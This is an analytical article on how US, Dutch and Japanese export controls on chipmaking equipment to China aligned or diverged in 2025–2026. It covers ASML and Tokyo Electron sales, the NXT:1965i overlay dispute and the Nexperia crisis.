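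Alignment on equipment for advanced fabs stalled more clearly. The United States blocks shipments of any American tool, however basic, to an advanced Chinese fab. The allies restrict only certain advanced tools, so their suppliers can backfill for some of the blocked American ones. The gap between US and allied rules widened for a few weeks in autumn 2025, when the affiliates rule extended US restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed firms, and narrowed again when Washington suspended the rule.

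Copying the US blacklist would not have stopped every Chinese chipmaker from getting equipment. McGuire named SMIC's Tianjin subsidiary and XMC, a subsidiary of YMTC, among the listed companies that could still get equipment under more lenient licensing. Other fabs linked to Huawei were not listed, and some were across the street from listed fabs.

The components gap concerns the parts that Chinese toolmakers can buy, such as vacuum pumps, power generators and gas-delivery units. The United States has put most of these toolmakers on the Entity List. The allies control components only if they are specially designed for tools on the country-wide lists. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing suppliers, so a Japanese part can replace an American one.

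Ball (2025), a former White House adviser on AI, told the same hearing that there were "large gaps" in the controls on chipmaking equipment. He called the result the "worst of both worlds" because American firms lose revenue while China keeps advancing, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China’s chipmaking* (2025). The allies did not match the American listings of December 2024, mostly of toolmakers, but they did not loosen any controls in 2025 either.

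Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, also testified that controls on chipmaking tools made abroad depend on foreign governments to implement them, and that the United States had only two officers working specifically on export controls for China (The Star's *‘Close the loopholes’* (2025)). Those limits are a practical reason to prefer rules adopted by allied governments to American rules imposed from outside.

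### What firms can do for SMIC South

SMIC South is China's most advanced fab and has the country's largest 7-nanometre production line. The table shows what suppliers from each country could do for it at the end of 2025, assuming the Dutch and Japanese companies ship from their home countries.

| | US firm | Dutch firm | Japanese firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell a tool on its country's control list | No | Only with a Dutch licence | Only with a METI licence |
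| Sell an unlisted tool | No | Generally yes | Generally yes |
| Supply parts specially designed for a listed tool | No | Usually needs a licence | Usually needs a licence |
| Supply generic parts | No | Generally yes | Generally yes |
| Send an engineer to repair a tool | No | Yes, if any controlled parts, software or technology are licensed | Yes, on the same condition |

"Generally" allows for the two allies' catch-all controls on sales connected with weapons.

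Suppose SMIC South wants to replace an etching tool with a model too basic to be on any country's export control list. Lam Research cannot sell SMIC South a replacement, repair the old tool or send a pump for it. Tokyo Electron can do all three from Japan.

If the fab wants another immersion scanner instead, ASML would need a Dutch licence to sell it a 1970i or anything better. McGuire accepts that the allies restrict sales of some advanced tools to these fabs, so the Dutch government would probably refuse.

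The Dutch and Japanese additions to their control lists in 2025 ended the fab's automatic access to advanced inspection systems and some other tools. Its access to unlisted tools and to allied engineers stayed the same.

### Japan and CXMT

Japan had helped to stop one American control before Trump returned. Biden officials seriously considered blocking CXMT from buying American technology, but did not because Japan objected, according to Hawkins and colleagues. CXMT is China's leading maker of DRAM and is trying to develop high-bandwidth memory. The December 2024 package left it off the Entity List.

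Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* relayed a similar account from the *South China Morning Post*, which attributed the omission partly to Japan's influence. Tokyo Electron was a major supplier to CXMT and had earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China in the previous half-year. Investors evidently thought the milder package was good for Japanese toolmakers. When news of it broke in November, Tokyo Electron's shares rose by as much as 10 per cent and Kokusai Electric's by 23 per cent.

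Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA had also lobbied for months against unilateral restrictions on Huawei's suppliers, including CXMT. They argued that the restrictions would put them at a disadvantage to Tokyo Electron and ASML, whose governments had not agreed to the same limits. Japan and the American toolmakers therefore wanted the same outcome, and it is difficult to say which had more influence.

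Japan's strong concern is also a little strange, since the allied exemption would have protected most sales from Japan even if Washington had listed CXMT. Tokyo may have expected the Americans to ask for a matching restriction. It also had reason to fear China, which was threatening in September 2024 to retaliate if Japan imposed further chip controls (Fortune, 2024).

The CXMT proposal was among the priorities that Biden's team handed to Trump's officials, but McGuire found in November 2025 that the company was still not on the list. American engineers were barred from helping with its advanced production, but he thought the equipment controls were much harder to enforce without a listing. The curb on CXMT stalled under both administrations, so Japan's resistance to it cannot have been a reaction to Trump's trade policy.

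### Would wider bans help China's toolmakers?

Opponents of wider bans argue that such bans would speed up the growth of China's own tool industry. Chinese fabs have little reason to risk production on untested domestic machines while they can buy from ASML, but they have no choice if they expect to lose that supply. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Centre, said in a July 2026 report carried by Euronext that US controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography".

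Van der Lugt was reacting to news that Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The company planned to deliver them to major Chinese chipmakers during 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Liu (2026) reported in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that analysts thought ASML's dominance was safe unless the United States intervened.

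The Dutch government has put its objection in more commercial terms. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that broad measures could significantly affect the revenue of chip companies, including Dutch ones, and weaken their market position. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, he also saw a contradiction in American policy, because Washington wanted to stop sales of older DUV tools while allowing Nvidia to sell China its H200 AI chips, which only some of the newest EUV machines can make. This criticism is fair, but it is irrelevant to whether the older tools are dangerous.

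Aishengna's progress can support either side. Aishengna was developing immersion machines while ASML could still sell many of its own to China, so continued sales evidently do not prevent Chinese competition. But Chinese fabs had watched the controls tighten for years and knew that Congress wanted to go further, so the threat of a ban may have given them much the same reason to support a local supplier as an actual ban would.

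A ban would delay China for longer if Chinese replacements are further off. Analysts at the bank UBS expected China to make immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years (TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*). McGuire estimated in 2025 that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a generation first sold in 2004. These estimates are compatible because a company can manufacture a scanner years before the machine is fast and reliable enough for a competitive fab, and ASML spent two decades improving its own.

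In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in the field, thinks China is further behind than UBS does and reaches the opposite conclusion to McGuire's. The engineer argues that selling China some immersion scanners keeps local competitors out of its fabs, so time favors Washington. If ASML had to abandon the roughly 350 scanners already in China, Aishengna could service them, take them apart and collect operating data that even the fabs cannot see now.

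This is a good argument against a servicing ban, but a weaker one against a ban on new sales, because ASML could keep maintaining the existing machines. Chinese fabs would also lose production whenever they let someone dismantle a working scanner. The engineer's claim about the value of the data could be right, but outsiders can't easily check it.

Supporters of wider bans think waiting is the bigger risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimated that China's existing immersion machines could almost certainly print the 1.6 million AI chip dies that Huawei wanted in 2026. It concedes that a ban would cost ASML revenue, cause deep friction with the Netherlands and probably provoke Chinese retaliation, but it considers continued sales far more harmful. However, if China already has enough machines for Huawei's 2026 target, a ban on new sales would slow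 later growth without reducing current output, so the institute also wants to restrict servicing.

The argument that a ban on scanners would strengthen China's tool industry is weakest when applied to components, because a Japanese company that sells precision parts to a Chinese toolmaker helps it compete with ASML and Tokyo Electron. Anyone who opposes a scanner ban for that reason should support restricting parts. In 2026, members of Congress asked the administration to press allies for country-wide controls on all the equipment and subcomponents that China cannot make itself, with deadlines (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*). The allies can reasonably worry that agreeing would lead to lost revenue and retaliation.

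### The Dutch machine outside the overlay limit

In April 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about ASML's Twinscan NXT:1965i, an immersion machine that the Dutch controls appeared not to cover. Citing recent reports, Moolenaar said ASML planned to start shipping it to China by the end of the year (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026)). He accused the company of reviving a discontinued model to get around the controls, and compared the machine to Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed to fall just below the US limits.

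The dispute is over dedicated chuck overlay, the misalignment between patterns that a scanner prints while the same chuck, or wafer holder, carries the wafer. Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology publication, considers low overlay essential for multipatterning.

The Dutch and Japanese controls both stop at an overlay of 2.4 nanometres, so a scanner with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres would need no licence, even if its lens could print features as fine as a controlled scanner's. The US rule for restricted fabs also has an upper limit. The Netherlands had not relaxed its controls or fallen behind Washington on this point.

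Moolenaar wanted the Dutch to treat the 1965i at least as strictly as the better 1980i for every Chinese fab. If they refused, he wanted the Commerce Department to remove the upper limit from its own rule and, if necessary, apply that rule to shipments from the Netherlands.

He pointed out that ASML markets the machine for volume production of chips below 20 nanometres, which includes chips the United States counts as advanced. The 1965i may not be good at making 7-nanometre chips, but it could still help a fab that makes them. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and only a dozen or so are the most critical. A fab could use the 1965i for easier layers and save its better scanners for the difficult ones.

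In 2025, before the dispute, ASML told Nieuwsuur that governments decide which customers may receive which systems by requiring licences and then granting or refusing them. By that standard, a company that sells a machine needing no licence is following the rules. The dispute also shows a weakness in the American Enterprise Institute's proposal to control tools by measurable properties such as overlay, because a company can offer a machine that falls just outside any published limit.

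The dispute had not clearly ended by early December 2026. The Dutch limit was still 2.40 nanometres, and no one had publicly confirmed that ASML had shipped the machine or that Washington had changed its own limit. The MATCH Act, which senators had attached to their version of the annual defence bill, would ban the sale of all immersion scanners to China, making the overlay figure irrelevant. If it fails and the Dutch list stays the same, ASML will be able to ship the 1965i from the Netherlands without a licence.

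## What China bought from Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

ASML sold China roughly a tenth less equipment in 2025 than in 2024, and sales to China by Japan's five biggest toolmakers fell for the first time on record. These figures show no obvious sign that allied alignment weakened under Trump. Dutch and Japanese companies did sell far more than American ones to Chinese firms on US restriction lists, but that gap opened before he returned to office.

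If the Netherlands or Japan had quietly loosened its licensing, its toolmakers' sales to China would probably have grown faster than those of American rivals still under US rules. Sales to particular fabs would be better evidence, but toolmakers rarely disclose their Chinese revenue by customer. A congressional committee obtained those figures, but only for sales up to early 2025.

### The Select Committee's figures

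*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published on 7 October 2025, reports on an 11-month investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Moolenaar chairs. ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA gave the committee sales figures for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee assumed these figures were accurate and showed each company the findings about it. It cites most of the underlying data only as documents on file, so outsiders can't check much of the analysis.

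The five companies sold China $38 billion of equipment and services in 2024, which was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and made up 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue. American companies depended on China about as much as the allied ones did. The committee's press release, *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), puts China's share of 2024 revenue at 44 per cent for Tokyo Electron, 42 for Lam, 41 for KLA and 36 for both ASML and Applied Materials.

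The finding that matters most for alignment is that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined revenue from what the committee calls restricted entities more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, to $4.2 billion. ASML earned $2.98 billion of this and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion. The three American companies' revenue from restricted entities fell by 56 per cent over the same period, to $786 million.

"Restricted" companies are those on at least one of three US lists, along with their known affiliates. Of the three, only the Entity List restricts exports. The second is a Treasury list that limits American investment, and the third is a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. A restricted company was therefore not necessarily barred from buying from American firms. CXMT, for example, counts as restricted although it was never on the Entity List.

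Washington also licensed some sales to companies on the Entity List. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 of them and denied 22. The rest were still pending or had gone back to the company without a decision.

### How much of the increase was backfilling

Because ASML's and Tokyo Electron's total sales to China were also growing, the committee calculated the share that went to restricted customers, which rose by 50 per cent. If sales to those customers tripled, total sales to China must have doubled (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2).

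The dollar amounts in the table are approximate. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion was 21.3 per cent of its China revenue, so its total China revenue was about $5.8 billion. ASML's China revenue was about $11.6 billion at the committee's exchange rate, or 36 per cent of its worldwide sales.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron, sales to restricted customers | At most $1.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
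| ASML and Tokyo Electron, all sales to China | At most $8.7 billion | About $17.4 billion |
| Restricted customers' share of those sales | About 16% | About 24% |
| Three American firms, sales to restricted customers | About $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |

If restricted customers had stayed at 16 per cent of the total, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have sold them about $2.8 billion in 2024. About half of the increase therefore came from general growth in the two companies' Chinese business, and the other half came from a shift towards restricted customers.

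Part of that shift comes from the way the committee counted, because it included a sale only if the customer was already restricted at the time. The US added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, so YMTC's purchases from ASML and Tokyo Electron would count in 2023 and 2024 but mostly not in 2022, even if they had stayed the same.

The committee also used a fixed list of companies restricted as of February 2025, even if they were not restricted when they bought the tools. Allied sales to these companies also rose greatly, so the counting method does not explain everything. But the contrast with American firms in 2024 almost disappears.

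| Share of worldwide revenue, 2024 | ASML and Tokyo Electron | Lam and KLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From companies restricted by February 2025 | 19% | 20% |
| From companies already restricted at the time of sale | 9% | 2% |

American companies were just as eager to sell to Chinese chipmakers that Washington had not yet listed. Lam's sales to already restricted customers fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all the companies on the February 2025 list rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that some of the new buyers were taking the place of listed ones. The allied companies differed by selling much more to customers after Washington had listed them.

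Most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's extra sales to restricted customers did not replace American ones. American sales to these customers fell by about $1 billion, while allied sales rose by at least $2.8 billion. Even if the two companies had captured all the lost American sales, that would account for little more than a third of the rise. ASML also made about 70 per cent of the allied sales in 2024, and no American company makes a competing scanner.

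Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is a better guide to the business that Lam, Applied Materials and KLA could have lost. But it is an upper limit, because some of Tokyo Electron's products have no American rival. ASML's sales matter more if the concern is China's ability to make advanced chips.

ASML's American operations were also involved with these customers. In 2023 and 2024 the company applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn (another Chinese chipmaker, since listed by Washington) and ASML's own repair subsidiaries in China. The Commerce Department had not approved any of the applications that the committee saw. ASML may still have been able to service the machines from the Netherlands because of the allied exemption.

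The full-year figures end in 2024, so they show a gap that Trump inherited. For 2025, the committee annualised sales data that ran only to March or April. On that basis, ASML and Tokyo Electron appeared to be selling slightly less to restricted customers than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. The drop is a little surprising, since Washington had just added companies to its lists, which should have raised the figure. But ASML's Chinese business picked up sharply later in the year, after the committee's data ended.

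### ASML's sales in 2025 and 2026

ASML reported that its worldwide system sales, which exclude servicing, rose from €21.8 billion in 2024 to €24.5 billion in 2025. China's share fell from 41 to 33 per cent, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. These figures imply that system sales to China fell from about €8.9 billion to about €8.1 billion.

Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's total sales in 2024 at 36 per cent. That total includes servicing, so comparing this share with the 33 per cent for 2025 makes the fall look much smaller than it was.

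ASML had expected a steeper drop. In July 2025 it forecast that China would provide about a quarter of its revenue that year, Caixin Global reports. A quarter of system sales would have been €6.1 billion, about €2 billion less than China bought. ASML said its DUV business in China had been "stronger than anticipated".

More generous Dutch licensing could have caused this, but the quarterly figures make that look unlikely.

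| Quarter | China's share of ASML's system sales |
| --- | --- |
| January to March 2025 | 27% |
| April to June 2025 | 27% |
| July to September 2025 | 42% |
| October to December 2025 | 36% |
| January to March 2026 | 19% |

The figures for mid-2025 come from The Edge Singapore, and those for early 2025 and early 2026 come from a Nikkei report summarised by TrendForce (2026). The Dutch did not change their rules on scanners in the summer of 2025, when China's share rose sharply, or that winter, when it fell sharply. ASML's products sold for an average of about $42 million each in 2024, so the timing of a few dozen deliveries can greatly change a quarter's figures.

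China supplied 43 per cent of Lam's revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Lam was under the stricter American rules, yet its China share was almost the same as ASML's, which suggests that Chinese fabs were simply buying a lot of equipment that summer. Lam's China share is also volatile, at 26 per cent in the June quarter of 2026 and 35 per cent in the next one.

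ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, predicted that sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026 and attributed this to customer demand, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). By October 2026, the company expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

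But ASML's total sales had grown sharply, and it forecast €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). A fifth of that is about €9 billion, compared with about €10.2 billion in 2024. China's spending was on course to fall by only about an eighth, even though its share of ASML's sales was heading for a little over half its 2024 level. The share had fallen mainly because chipmakers elsewhere were ordering so much. By then Fouquet was calling Chinese demand strong.

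### Immersion machines

The committee's unit figures are more informative than revenue because they separate immersion machines from cheaper ones. China bought 26 per cent of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024.

After the Dutch controls of 2023, Chinese orders for two of the newly restricted models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, dropped to zero in 2024. Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

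This is the strongest evidence in the sales figures that a Dutch control worked, and it also shows how quickly Chinese buyers adjusted. The 1980i is suitable for the ordinary 28-nanometre chips that many of the buyers said they were making, but it can also produce 7-nanometre chips. The committee suspects that China was stockpiling the 1980i.

The 1980i now needs a Dutch licence, so the number ASML shipped to China in 2025 would be a good test of Dutch policy, but no public count appears to be available.

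ASML's worldwide figures only partly show what China bought. The company sold 279 DUV machines in 2025, down from 374 in 2024, but the drop was in the simpler types, and revenue from immersion machines rose by about €0.6 billion. ASML attributes that rise to makers of leading-edge chips investing in AI, so much of it probably came from outside China. Chinese purchases of immersion machines could have risen or fallen.

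### Japan's falling sales

Tokyo Electron's dependence on China has been falling for longer than ASML's. China accounted for half of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the second quarter of 2024, 34 per cent in early 2025 and 27 per cent in early 2026, according to 齐 (2026), *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report.

Tokyo Electron's total revenue was almost flat in the year to March 2026, at ¥2,443.5 billion (Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026)). China had supplied more than 40 per cent of revenue the year before, and the company's finance chief expected it to supply about 35 per cent this time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. If the forecast was right, Tokyo Electron's sales in China fell by at least 12 per cent.

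Combined sales to China by Japan's five largest toolmakers also fell that year, by 12 per cent to ¥1.47 trillion. Sales fell by nearly 20 per cent for Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric, which make tools for forming circuits on the wafer. They rose for Advantest and Disco, which mainly sell equipment for testing and packaging finished chips.

Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, attributes the fall to Chinese competition. But Mark Dougherty, who runs Tokyo Electron's American unit, said in Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) that the whole industry's sales to China had begun to decline in 2025, partly because of new regulations.

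Chinese competition is large enough to explain the fall. China's market for chipmaking tools was flat in 2025, at $49.3 billion. Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated that domestic suppliers' share rose by six percentage points in the year to mid-2025, to 21 per cent (Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025)). Six percentage points of that market is about $3 billion a year, roughly twice what the five Japanese companies lost.

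But competition does not explain why only some kinds of Japanese equipment lost sales. Between 2021 and 2025, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10 to 21 per cent in wafer-processing tools and from 19 to 36 per cent in testing and packaging, according to the Japanese research firm MIR. The Japanese companies were growing in testing and packaging, where Chinese rivals had gained the most share.

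Export controls may be part of the reason, since they apply mainly to wafer-processing tools. Chinese fabs may also have bought more of those tools than they needed in 2023 and 2024, and the AI boom has raised demand for testing equipment. None of this fits well with Japan relaxing its controls.

A Nikkei analysis of customs records, cited by Tom's Hardware, found that China imported more than $42 billion of chip tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025. These totals cover the whole period, so they don't show whether imports changed in 2025. They do give an idea of how much allied equipment is already in China, where new limits on sales would not affect it.

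### Why sales are a poor measure of the rules

The committee did not look for illegal sales and does not accuse any of the five companies of breaking the law. Large legal sales are evidence of what the rules allow, not of whether governments enforce them, so the $4.2 billion cannot count as slippage in allied alignment unless the allies had previously blocked those sales.

Timing also distorts the figures. Some toolmakers told the committee that customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers ship Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Part of the boom that alarmed Congress in 2025 was therefore backlog. Stockpiling instead moves sales earlier, because a fab that buys early to beat a possible ban will buy less later even if the ban never comes.

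The three American toolmakers faced stricter rules, but their sales to China also grew between 2022 and 2024, though by less than half, according to the committee's totals. China was adding a lot of capacity for older chips, and many of the same machines can make both old and advanced ones. The committee concluded that only country-wide bans would work, a demand later included in the MATCH Act.

Falling sales don't prove that the controls held, either. If the Dutch government had approved the export of two scanners in 2025 to a fab it would have refused a year earlier, the controls would have weakened, and the difference could matter a lot to the fab. But two scanners wouldn't be noticeable in €8 billion of sales to China, especially in a year when the total fell.

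## The US affiliates rule, its suspension and the Nexperia dispute

The clearest case in 2025 of a US reversal leaving an ally exposed involved Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes transistors, diodes and other simple parts for cars and household electronics. In late September, a new US rule put Nexperia under Entity List restrictions because of its Chinese owner, Wingtech. The Dutch government intervened in the company the next day, China restricted the company's exports, and carmakers ran short of chips. The US suspended the rule six weeks after it took effect, as part of a truce with China.

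The Nexperia case matters more for whether allies can trust American rules to last. It offers little evidence about controls on advanced chipmaking, because Nexperia's products aren't needed to make a 7-nanometre processor.

### How the affiliates rule works

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions applied to a listed organisation and its branches, but not to a legally separate subsidiary unless the US listed that too. US officials worried that a listed company could set up a new firm and keep buying through it.

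The affiliates rule took effect on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025). It extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed organisations hold, directly or indirectly, a combined stake of at least 50 per cent. The Treasury has long used the same test for its financial sanctions.

Suppose two listed companies, A and B, own 35 per cent and 15 per cent of company C. Together they own 50 per cent, so the rule restricts C. The stricter of the two listings applies to C, regardless of which owner has the larger stake.

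If C owns half of company D, the rule restricts D as well, although A and B together have an economic stake of only 25 per cent in it (half of 50). Once C reaches the threshold, the rule treats it like a listed company and does not multiply the percentages down the chain.

Exporters must work out who owns their customers, and they are liable even for good-faith mistakes. A large minority holding does not trigger the restrictions, but exporters must treat it as a warning sign. The Commerce Department expected the Entity List part of the rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year. That seems low for a rule that covers an unknown number of companies, unless many exporters would rather drop a customer than apply.

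The Dutch chipmaker NXP sold Nexperia to Chinese investors in 2017. Wingtech took a majority stake in December 2019, which it holds through Yuching Holding. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 over evidence that it had helped the Chinese government acquire sensitive American chip technology, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026). The listing did not at first cover Nexperia, because it was a separate Dutch company, but the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to it because of Wingtech's majority stake.

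The rule applies wherever the subsidiary is, so Nexperia's location in the Netherlands did not exempt it. The allied exemption did not apply either, because it covers allied toolmakers' sales to China, not a Chinese-owned European company's purchases from America. Nexperia could ask to be excluded from Wingtech's entry. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide such requests. They must vote unanimously to change an existing entry, so any one department could keep Nexperia under the restrictions.

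### American warnings and the Dutch order

The United States had wanted changes at Nexperia for months. *Nexperia-gate* (Van Gerven, 2025) quotes a March 2025 Rhodium Group note arguing that the United States wanted the Dutch government to "finish the job" of ending Chinese ownership of the company.

A Dutch court ruling that quotes the minutes of a 12 June meeting is the best evidence of what American officials asked for. According to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), the State Department's nonproliferation bureau told Dutch officials it was a problem that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was also the Chinese owner. The Americans added that "it is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced."

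Replacing Zhang Xuezheng would not have changed who owned Nexperia, so the company would still have fallen under the 50 per cent test. It could only have helped Nexperia get an exemption. Tan reports from the court documents that Dutch officials relayed to the company that it might get one if it removed him. Tan also says the Dutch knew the rule was coming.

The Dutch government gives a different reason for what it did next. In a timeline for parliament dated 2 December, economic affairs minister Vincent Karremans wrote that Nexperia had approached the ministry in late 2023 to discuss security concerns about its ownership (Karremans (2025), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*). By then the British government had forced Nexperia to sell a chip factory in Newport, and Germany had decided to exclude the company from subsidy schemes. From July 2025 the Dutch also talked to Beijing,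 because some possible solutions needed Chinese consent.

On 18 September, the ministry received reports that Zhang Xuezheng was moving money, technology and intellectual property out of Nexperia to a foreign company that he controlled and mostly owned. There were also advanced plans to close or greatly shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites. On 25 September, Karremans decided in principle to intervene, and he issued an order on 30 September.

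He used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block, for up to a year, company decisions that could harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or survival in Europe. It left Zhang Xuezheng in his job and Wingtech in possession of its shares, so Tan and others' description of it as seizing control of the company is too strong.

On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, to investigate the company. The court provisionally suspended Zhang Xuezheng, the chief executive, almost immediately. After a hearing the following week, it confirmed the suspension, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. *Government intervention*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff,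 lists conflicts of interest, Zhang's conduct and broken commitments to the Dutch government among the court's grounds.

### China restricts exports, and carmakers run short

On 4 October, China told the Dutch government that it was imposing an export control on Nexperia that day. Nexperia's Chinese sites needed a licence for every delivery abroad, which at first worked much like a ban.

The measure was effective because of how Nexperia divides its work. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (19 November 2025) says the company makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines to be cut into chips, packaged and tested. Nexperia's Chinese arm told Yicai Global that one Chinese plant, in Dongguan, had handled about 70 per cent of the company's shipments (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply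 Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

A shortage of simple chips can stop a car plant because carmakers cannot quickly replace them. Nexperia's parts control systems such as airbags and lighting, and a substitute must meet the same reliability standards before a carmaker can use it. Stocks were also low. Volvo and Volkswagen warned in late October that they might have to close factories, and the Dutch ministry confirmed that some of Nexperia's customers had stopped production. According to Tan, European carmakers did not find a workaround until January 2026.

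The Dutch order explains China's measure against Nexperia better than the American rule does, though Tan thinks China was probably responding to the rule. China acted four days after the order and two days after the court first moved against Zhang Xuezheng. It targeted only Nexperia, although the US rule affected subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies everywhere. Beijing also kept demanding that The Hague revoke the order even after settling with Washington, as BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry* reported.

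### The truce and the two suspensions

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce at the end of October 2025. According to Tan, the United States would lower some tariffs and suspend the affiliates rule for a year, while China would pause its export controls on rare earths and curb chemicals used to make fentanyl. China also committed to letting Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) formally suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. This loosened US chip controls, because unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers could again buy American goods without an Entity List licence, provided no other control applied. The Netherlands and Japan had no equivalent rule to suspend.

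The Dutch seem to have had little part in the deal on Nexperia's exports. According to Karremans's timeline, the news came from a White House fact sheet on 1 November. More than two weeks later, he told parliament that his ministry was still checking reports of how the arrangement would work. But he also said the Netherlands had been discussing solutions with both Washington and Beijing, so the Americans may have raised Nexperia partly at Dutch request.

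On 19 November, after Dutch officials had held talks in Beijing, Karremans suspended his order. Less than a week earlier, he had told *The Guardian* that he "would do it all again". He said he had suspended the order because China appeared to be granting export permission to companies from Europe and elsewhere, suspension would help the talks, and the court's measures still protected Nexperia. The company still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

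| Measure | Took effect | What it did | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | Put majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies under the same restrictions | Suspended from 10 November 2025 |
| Dutch order | 30 September 2025 | Let the minister block harmful decisions at Nexperia | Suspended on 19 November 2025, except for a duty to report transfers |
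| Chinese export control | 4 October 2025 | Required licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites | Exemptions and licences from November 2025, but still formally in force in early December |

*Dutch court orders Nexperia investigation*, a Reuters report carried by Business Reporter, states that all three governments retracted their measures. This is slightly imprecise, since China mainly began to grant permission and the other two only suspended their measures.

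### Did The Hague act for Washington?

In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), dated 14 October, Karremans told parliament that he had issued the order without taking instructions from or consulting any other country. He informed Britain and Germany the day he issued it, because Nexperia has factories there, and told the United States almost immediately afterwards because of the affiliates rule.

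Some members of parliament were sceptical. In the debate of 4 December (Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*), Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt said that, after reading the court's ruling, he found it almost unimaginable that the Americans had not been actively involved.

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that the order came one day after the US rule. But Karremans had decided in principle four days before the rule took effect, and a week after the first reports about Zhang Xuezheng. The one-day gap is therefore weaker evidence of American influence than it first appears, though such influence remains possible because the Dutch already knew the rule was coming.

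The Dutch government's own *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) provides more awkward evidence. It says the government had worked with China "from day one" on a solution that would both secure Nexperia's exemption from the affiliates rule and counter the chief executive's actions. The exemption was therefore one of the government's aims in the crisis, whether or not it was a reason for the order. Karremans's denial that he consulted anyone about the order is also narrow, because it could be true even though American officials had made their wishes clear in June.

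On the other hand, the order was a poor way to satisfy Washington, which wanted Zhang Xuezheng gone, because it did not remove him. Karremans told parliament that he had no assurance that the directors would go to court. He also gave a reason for the order that makes sense without American pressure. He said that Europe depended on China for packaging and China depended on Europe for wafers, but that Europe would depend on China for both if the European factories closed.

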